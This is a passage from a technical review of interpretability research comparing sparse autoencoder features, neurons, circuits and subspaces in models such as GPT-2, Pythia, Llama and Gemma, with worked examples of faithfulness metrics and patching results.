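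Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with partly random versions. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The looser version came close to ordinary SAEs on every test. In one design it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and in another it scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. It was at least as good at editing a fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The fully fixed version matched an ordinary SAE at detecting concepts with a single feature, but it explained only 58% of the variance and was clearly worse at editing, scoring about 0.6 compared with 0.73.

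The directions in the looser version are only partly random. Each can turn up to 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine of 0.8), so training can determine up to 36% of its squared length. Learned directions evidently help with reconstruction and editing. But on most tests, fully learned directions score nearly the same as those that must stay close to their random start, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular dictionary entry is a concept the model uses.

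Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, not SAEs in general. Comparing features across seeds makes up for some of what the tests lack. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still score well for interpretability, but few reappeared across seeds.

### Averages over features

Most scores for a whole dictionary also weight every entry equally, however much it contributes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and found that the ten most frequently firing features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. In a dictionary of 16,000 entries, an equally weighted average would give those ten features only 0.06% of the weight.

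They then ranked features by their average share of the activation. To test the explanations, they gave a language model an explanation of a feature and had it order three texts by how strongly each would activate that feature. The model got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap between the two groups is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it, but in TopK SAEs it was about 5 points. So the features that contribute most to a reconstruction are often somewhat harder to explain than an unweighted average would suggest.

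Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They rarely fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model changed its predictions in almost the same way. Classifying features by their effect on the output, rather than by when they fire, would therefore make these two concepts nearly one.

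Zhang and Wang argue that a good dictionary should match concepts to features one to one, with few features active at a time. A dictionary with too few entries would have to omit or merge concepts, and one with too many would contain duplicates or unused entries. On this view, a dictionary has a right size only once someone has decided how finely to divide the concepts. Depending on that decision, the network with colours and shapes could have six concepts or nine.

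### Choosing the size for the task

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task. Their tests support this advice. When they used a single feature to detect a property of a text, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size depended on the dataset. When they removed features to erase one concept without affecting others, larger dictionaries generally did worse.

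This answer works well when researchers can measure the task's result independently of the dictionary. Someone building a detector for harmful requests can compare dictionary sizes on labelled requests, and can include a partly random dictionary to see how much the learned features add. Seed dependence also matters less for such uses. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the most stable features from several runs into one dictionary, and after brief further training it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

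Dictionary size also complicates claims that a model lacks a concept. A researcher who finds no feature for deception in a dictionary of 16,000 entries can't tell whether the model lacks the concept, the dictionary is too small to include it, or several narrower features have absorbed it. A larger dictionary might reveal a missing feature, but it could also split an existing one into pieces that nobody recognises as deception.

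## Subject-verb agreement: neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

Unlike neurons, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features vary with the dictionary's size and the random seed, but most researchers gave up neurons as units because they are hard to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared the two in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations of 100 random SAE features and 100 random MLP neurons, then used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. When the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

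They also checked whether each feature simply matched a single neuron. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

But random neurons may not be typical of the neurons that do a particular job. To explain one behaviour, a researcher needs units that give a small circuit for it. Researchers often test units for this on subject-verb agreement, where a model must choose the verb form that matches the subject.

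### The agreement benchmark

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each test item is a pair of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For example, "The parents" takes "are" and "The parent" takes "is". In harder items, other nouns come between the subject and the verb. "The athlete that the managers like" takes "does", although the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

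The measure $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form. Two ratios then describe a circuit:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ comes from the full model, $m(C)$ from the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, $m(M \setminus C)$ from the model with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ from the model with everything ablated. Suppose "are" leads "is" by 5 points in the full model and by 1 point with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If ablating the circuit leaves a lead of 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because it means the circuit left little out.

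Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few features removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to get the same effect. Human raters gave the agreement features an average interpretability score of 62.3 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for the agreement neurons.

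The feature circuits also suggested how the model handles sentences like the one about the athlete. Some features detect the number of the subject, and others detect the start of the clause. At the end of the clause, attention moves the number information to the last position, where further features promote singular or plural verbs. However, the 86-node circuit that the researchers annotated for these sentences had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so this explanation accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance on them.

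Readable units can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers then read the 67 features in its circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. The researchers gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

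### Where to measure a neuron

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of the residual stream or of the output of an attention or MLP block. The term "MLP neuron" usually refers to a coordinate of the longer vector that the MLP's final projection compresses into the block's output.

Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons measured before the projection with circuits of output coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B. For each sentence type, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, which closed much of the gap between neurons and SAE features.

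One proposed explanation is that the neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats these coordinates differently from other directions. The MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) and the function sets negative values to zero, giving (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), the function leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of coordinates therefore changes what the network computes, so training may favor solutions that line up useful quantities with individual neurons.

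The MLP's output has no such function acting on it. Rotating the output coordinates and adjusting the rest of the network to match would leave the model's behavior almost unchanged. A single neuron also writes to all 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream. If its effect were spread evenly over them, a circuit of 100 output coordinates would capture about 2% of it.

### A better way to rank neurons

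SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but the difference depended on how Marks and colleagues searched for the neurons. Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect and kept the neurons with the highest estimates. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes with that activation. Because the gradient changes between the two activation values, they averaged it over ten points, a method called integrated gradients.

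Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which holds the attention pattern and most other non-linear parts of the model fixed at their values for the given sentence. A single gradient is then enough, with one correction. Llama's neurons multiply two values, and the ordinary rule credits each value with the whole product. For 3 × 2 = 6, the total credit would be 12, so RelP halves it.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in the unmodified model, which is about as sparse as circuits built from SAE features of the MLP output. RelP improved those feature circuits only slightly, so part of the features' earlier advantage came from a search method that handled neurons poorly. Neurons also came close to SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, where the size of the SAE's dictionary made little difference.

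The figure of 200 depends on several choices about what to count. A neuron that matters at two token positions counts as two nodes. The ablation covers only MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running, even though in the longer sentences they must carry the subject's number to the verb. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8.

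### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To answer the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder and found groups of features for the intermediate steps. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

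Their method found 257 neurons with high scores. From these they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that matched the transcoder's: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in line with the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

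They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 across 50 such questions. In most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

Transcoder features and neurons therefore both support the claim that a model passes through an intermediate step. The models also differed, which makes the claim more general but means that nobody has compared the two units on the same computation. The match between the groups is weaker evidence than the interventions, because the researchers knew the transcoder's categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. Applying the same multipliers to random sets of the other 234 would help show how specific the effects are.

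### Small circuits and readable units

A neuron can be essential to a small circuit and still be hard to describe. One layer-19 neuron in Llama's agreement circuit activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". Its automatic description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" for the positive side and "direct references to objects or concepts" for the negative side, which does not capture the neuron's role in agreement. Other neurons are clearer, including one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

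It is uncertain how much worse the agreement neurons are than features in this respect. Templeton and colleagues rated random neurons, and Marks and colleagues reported low ratings for "neurons" in their broader sense of the word. A fair comparison would have people rate the 200 agreement neurons alongside an equally faithful set of features from the same model.

SAE features have a different weakness, their reconstruction error, which was 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues included this error in their circuits as error nodes, each an uninterpreted vector counted as a single node. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing them from an agreement circuit for Gemma 2 2B completely destroyed performance. So even when the features are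 readable, they leave out some of what these models use for agreement. Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model itself.

Neurons now look like the better starting point for finding which parts of an MLP matter to a task, since they do as well as sparse autoencoder features and need no extra training. The case for features depends on whether people can understand and act on them, as in the experiment with professors and nurses.

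### Units made by multiplying vectors

Agreement also raises a problem for any list of separate concepts. A model that has registered one singular noun and one plural noun still needs to know which of them is the subject. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models solve this by combining a "filler" vector, for the item, with a "role" vector, for its position. The combination is a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The activation is then approximately

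$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the filler and role vectors, and $W$ and $b$ convert the result into the model's own coordinates.

For example, let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3). Simply adding them gives (3, 4), whichever animal does the chasing. With "subject" as (1, 0) and "object" as (0, 1), the products give different tables:

$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

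A dictionary could have separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but 80 nouns in two roles would need 160 entries, while the product of nouns and roles needs only 80 fillers and two roles.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they then replaced the model's activations for the task input with the equation's output. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's. One task was to put past-tense sentences into the present, which requires finding each verb's subject.

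They also edited parts of the activations by subtracting one product and adding another. In the present-tense task, they moved a relative clause from the object to the subject, which could require a verb in the clause to become plural. The model produced the expected sentence 95.8% of the time, compared with an average of 90.3% across 31 kinds of edit. Changing a word usually worked even if they edited only that word's position, but changing a role worked much less well unless they also edited later tokens. Information about structure is apparently spread over more tokens than information about the words.

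To test whether the model stores each pair separately, the researchers left some pairs out when fitting the equation. The fitting data might include "scientist" in other roles, for instance, but never as a subject. If the pairs were stored separately, the equation would have no way to predict the missing ones. Its predictions beat a strong chance baseline in nearly every model, and in GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

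This evidence avoids one problem with flexible alignment maps, because the fit uses only the activations, not the model's answers. But the researchers have to supply the roles, and a good fit doesn't show that the model uses every distinction in them. The sentences also follow only a few templates. The equation describes the activations without explaining how the network computes them.

The proposal is compatible with the neuron results. Llama's layer 19 neuron, which responds to plural subjects, seems to detect a combination of number and role. Llama 3.1 8B is one of seven language models in which McCoy and colleagues found filler-role structure. Researchers could therefore swap the roles of a singular and a plural noun in the model's activations and check whether this neuron changes as predicted.

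## The indirect-object circuit: heads, connections, token positions and subspaces

The main difficulty in indirect object identification is also tracking each noun's role. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Other researchers have since retested the circuit using connections, token positions, directions and single prompts as units, and some parts of the original claim have held up better than others.

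### Seven groups of heads

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 in the full model, which scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. They then worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes only what one head passes directly to a chosen later component. They sorted the heads they found into seven groups.

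| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "and", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job by attending to "and", the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "for", collect this information and steer later heads away from "John" |
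| Name movers | 3 | At "for", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Together, the heads find the names, discard any name that appears twice and output the one that is left. If this is right, repeating Mary's name as well should make the model rank the wrong name higher more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which this happened from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra mention was of John instead, the share was 0.4%. This evidence for the algorithm doesn't depend on a choice of unit inside the network, because the researchers changed only the text.

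"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit did not include them. It replaced their outputs with averages over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's.

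The backup heads show how compensation can make an ablation understate what a component does. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, which normally make the largest direct contribution to the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right answer. Removing any single MLP after the first left performance good, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit contains only heads and leaves every MLP running, so it does not fully explain how the model does the task.

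The researchers also tested whether the circuit was missing any heads. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did for random sets and whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, even though it left out heads that affect the answer. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

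### Six choices behind one percentage

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices that define an ablation. They compared seven earlier studies, including the original work on this circuit, and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | Original test of this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, SAE features | Heads |
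| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt | An average |
| Token positions | All of them, or specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt | Damage a normal run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

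Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves all the connections between the surviving heads in place. When Miller and colleagues kept only the specified connections at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% is a mismatch with the full model, because it means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model does. The circuit was therefore missing connections that normally reduce that name's lead. The result is more worrying because this test matches the original hypothesis most closely.

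Ablating at every token position, instead of only the specified ones, consistently lowered the score. Using activations from another three-name prompt instead of an average also lowered it, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. The score rose when the average covered more prompts. It was also higher for prompts in which the subject comes first (BABA), as in the example, than for those in which the indirect object comes first (ABBA). In these labels, A is the indirect object and B is the subject.

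Moving from nodes to edges can lower the score. In circuits for copying a token, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that testing with every outgoing connection of the chosen components overstated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with testing with only the chosen connections.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose a circuit produces these logit differences on two prompts:

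| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the percentage, which gives 2.25/2.25, or 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt before averaging gives 187.5%. The circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour on either prompt, but only the second method gives a score other than 100%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

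Prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate such an average. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit has "recovered" 10,000% of the model's difference. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

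The replacement value affects what the circuit has to include. Replacing activations with their average over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name is needed, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing them with zero would remove that information, so the circuit would also have to include the components that make the model produce a name. Miller and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs in the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, but not if it is replaced with the value from another input. Three automated search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

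The claim that these heads account for most of the model's average performance is still reasonable under the original type of ablation. The exact connections are less certain, and the 87% score depends on the test as well as the circuit.

### A direction through an idle layer

A head can also be too coarse a unit for describing what it passes on. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position of its first mention. They patched in outputs from prompts with one or both signals reversed. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16, which is close to the original value with the opposite sign.

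The position signal has only two values, because the repeated name is either first or second in the opening clause, so a single direction could carry it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for this direction with distributed alignment search, the method of trained alignment maps described earlier. They searched two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, both at the last token. They then patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. In the table, 100% means the patch completely removed the right name's average lead, and a higher figure means the wrong name was ahead.

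| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the correct name's lead, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of it. Makelov and colleagues explain this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies but cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

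Let $x = 1$ be the base and $x = 5$ the source. Patching either of the first two units alone leaves the output unchanged. Patching along the direction halfway between them adds 2 to both, so the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit, which carries the number. This happens because the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, activates the dormant second unit. The apparent link between gender and verb number in *Parasite Features* arises in the same way.

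The layer 8 MLP's final projection compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 dimensions, so activity in at least 2,304 dimensions is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the rest of the model. Removing this disconnected part from the MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

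Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might instead contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal but normally cancel out, so that patching one upsets the balance. In the toy network, rotating the hidden coordinates makes the halfway direction look like the natural carrier of the number. They prefer to call the MLP inactive in this task, partly because heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work and are therefore sensible units for an explanation. Calling the patching effect an "illusion" thus depends partly on accepting the model's components as meaningful units.

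### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how a network distributes information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because a direction that everyone accepts fails it. In the toy network, the third unit carries the number, but only part of its direction, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, can affect the output. Patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

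This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining vector, which Wu and colleagues left at its reduced value of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the vector defines, which amounts to stretching it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Stretching therefore removes Wu and colleagues' objection, although they write that it would strengthen it. However, the halfway direction now passes too, because only one line of hidden activity can affect the network's single output and both directions reduce to that line. The toy network therefore cannot be used to test whether the method separates good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2, the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so two directions need not reduce to the same line.

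Wu and colleagues also interpret the MLP result differently. They think a patch that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, and point out that the lead can shrink without changing the answer, for example if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Both groups still conclude that the MLP has little to do with name position, as the original circuit implied.

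The two ways of counting also affect what researchers find in single heads. When Wu and colleagues looked for name position in one layer 8 head at a time, their patches never produced the predicted answer. Patching heads 6 and 10 together produced it less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the whole attention output. They conclude that the information is distributed across heads. But heads 6 and 10 are the two S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues identified in this layer, and leaving out either one caused the largest drops. A head that narrows one name's lead without reversing it scores zero on this measure, so the single-head result is compatible with the role Wang and colleagues gave these heads.

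The direction in the residual stream is the best candidate for the position signal, since it kept most of its effect after its disconnected part was removed. But patching it also removed more of the lead than patching the whole stream did. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that the network does not normally produce an effect larger than that of the whole state. Units and subcircuits can have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active during an intervention.

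### A circuit for each prompt

All these tests average over prompts at some stage. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead trace a separate circuit for each prompt. A head's attention from one token to another depends on how well their vectors match along certain paired directions, which the researchers compute from the head's weights. They define a signal as what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. For each head that matters, they remove signals, most important first, until its attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become part of the circuit, and the researchers repeat the process for the heads that wrote them.

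They built 3,000 prompts, half in each name order, and compared the circuits for the prompts the model answered correctly. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus the fraction of their combined elements that appear in both. Suppose two circuits use the same heads and each has three signals, but they share only one signal. The distance is 0 if the elements are heads and $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$ if they are signals.

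In GPT-2, the circuits formed two clear families, one for each name order, and the templates' wording made little difference. Circuits in Pythia-160M grouped mainly by wording, and those in Gemma-2 2B followed neither pattern cleanly. The prompt groups generally became easier to separate as the researchers moved from components to connections and then to signals. In this analysis, the number of possible units in GPT-2 is 156 for components, 10,296 for connections and 658,944 for combinations of a connection and a direction.

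Head 9.9, one of the original name movers, appears in the representative circuits of both families and copies the right name in each. But the signals it receives at the last token in the two families point in roughly opposite directions. Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms to direct the same head. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

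The opposite directions at the last token are weak evidence for two mechanisms. A single position signal must take different values depending on whether the repeated name comes first or second, and these values could easily point in opposite directions. The "second item" signal is better evidence, because it arrives at the name itself and the other family has no counterpart. The two families' signals at the names are also nearly unrelated rather than opposite. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had a description that passed a statistical test.

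If each name order had its own mechanism, a circuit found on one order should do worse on the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports this comparison for circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. With one automated search method, the circuit found on ABBA prompts had a faithfulness of −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts. The circuit found on BABA prompts scored −0.25 on ABBA prompts and 0.12 on BABA prompts. The ABBA circuit did better on both orders, which would not be expected if the circuits were specialised, but neither circuit reproduced enough of the model's behaviour to show whether the two orders have separate mechanisms.

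Removing the "second item" signal from head 9.9's input would be a more direct test. If Franco and colleagues are right, the model's accuracy should fall when the indirect object comes second and change little when it comes first. Their results from prompts in several languages suggest that the distinction between heads and signals matters more widely. In mGPT, a multilingual model, translations of a prompt used many of the same components, but some of the signals between them were specific to each language.

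## Copying rare and common words: 75 circuits and one computation

When two sets of prompts give different circuits for the same task, the model may have two mechanisms, or the search may have found two descriptions of one mechanism. Indirect-object prompts can't easily separate these possibilities, because reversing the names also changes the task slightly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. They use the term "phantom specialisation" for circuits whose structure suggests separate mechanisms but which are interchangeable in use.

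### The copying task and the pruning rule

Each prompt is a list of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distractors, then the same five words again. The model should continue with the target. In a shortened version, "river candle spoon garden cloud pencil river candle spoon", the target is "garden". Models usually do this in two steps. A previous-token head records at "garden" that the word before it was "spoon". At the second "spoon", an induction head finds this record and copies "garden" to the output.

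The study used Pythia models because their training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each word occurs in it. They defined four frequency bands, centred on about 2.4 occurrences per million tokens for the rarest and 100 for the most common. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. Prompts in the control condition used words sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency, while each of the remaining prompts used words from a single band.

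The researchers tested five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions. For each model and condition, they made three independent draws of words and prompts and extracted a circuit from each, which gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time, which makes its results harder to interpret.

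The search algorithm, ACDC, starts with every connection between attention heads and MLPs and tests them one by one. It replaces what an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. It then deletes the edge for good if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{C \setminus e}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_C) < \tau$$

Here $p$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens, $p_C$ is the current circuit's, $p_{C \setminus e}$ is that circuit's with edge $e$ removed, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The researchers used the control condition to choose a threshold $\tau$ for each model, then applied that threshold to every band.

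The results of this rule can be arbitrary. If two edges carry nearly the same information and either is almost enough, the algorithm can delete one with little loss but must then keep the other. Which one it keeps may depend on small differences between prompts. Small losses also add up. In the 410-million-parameter model, $\tau$ was 0.00025, but the finished circuit's divergence from the full model was about 0.285, more than a thousand times larger.

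### Circuits that look specialised

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 36.6% of their combined edges. Circuits for the rarest words were also larger than those for the most common, with 2,567 edges against 2,024. A researcher with one circuit per band could easily conclude that the model has partly separate mechanisms for rare words.

But two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5% of their combined edges. Across the five models, circuits from the same band overlapped only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points more than circuits from different bands, so nearly all the structural difference appears even when word frequency stays the same. The gap was statistically reliable, which means frequency does slightly affect which edges the algorithm keeps.

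Repeated extraction also showed that the apparently specialised edges were unstable. Of the edges found in only one condition, 87% to 93% appeared in just one of that condition's three draws. Yet circuits from different draws of the same band worked as well on each other's prompts as on their own, with 99.0% to 101.7% of the accuracy. The researchers recommend extracting at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most extractions.

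### Circuits that work on each other's words

In a transfer test, researchers run a circuit extracted under one condition on prompts from another. In the largest model, circuits averaged 87.9% on their own condition and 85.6% on the others. In all five models, circuits scored between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points higher on their own condition.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves when a circuit's other edges are added to a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the circuit's own condition and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% transferred. The paper describes the added edges as unique to one condition. However, in every model the gain on the circuit's own condition equals the whole difference in accuracy between the strict core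 and the full circuit, so the test must have added all the edges outside the core, including any shared by two to four conditions. The test shows that whole circuits transfer, but it doesn't isolate the edges unique to one condition.

A larger core provides better evidence about those edges. It contains the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In the models above 70 million parameters, it closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits, so edges found in only one or two conditions added almost no accuracy.

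The bands differed in one way that doesn't show up in the averages. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the two rarer bands, whose own circuits averaged about 83%. Circuits from the rarer bands showed no such drop on common words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Comparing circuits of equal size would test this explanation directly.

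They also suggest that the circuits' small advantage on their own frequency band comes from replacing activations with ones from corrupted prompts, because the advantage vanished when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, circuits in the three largest models got almost every answer wrong, which left little to compare. With average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, but it was larger in those three models, at 5 to 7 points. The evidence is strong that the bands share most of their computation, but frequency may still have a small effect.

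The researchers also patched the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and almost equally often within and across bands. These figures come from the layer where patching worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then, the output depends almost entirely on the stream at that position, so a successful patch reveals little about how the model found the answer.

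### Scoring by source and by edge

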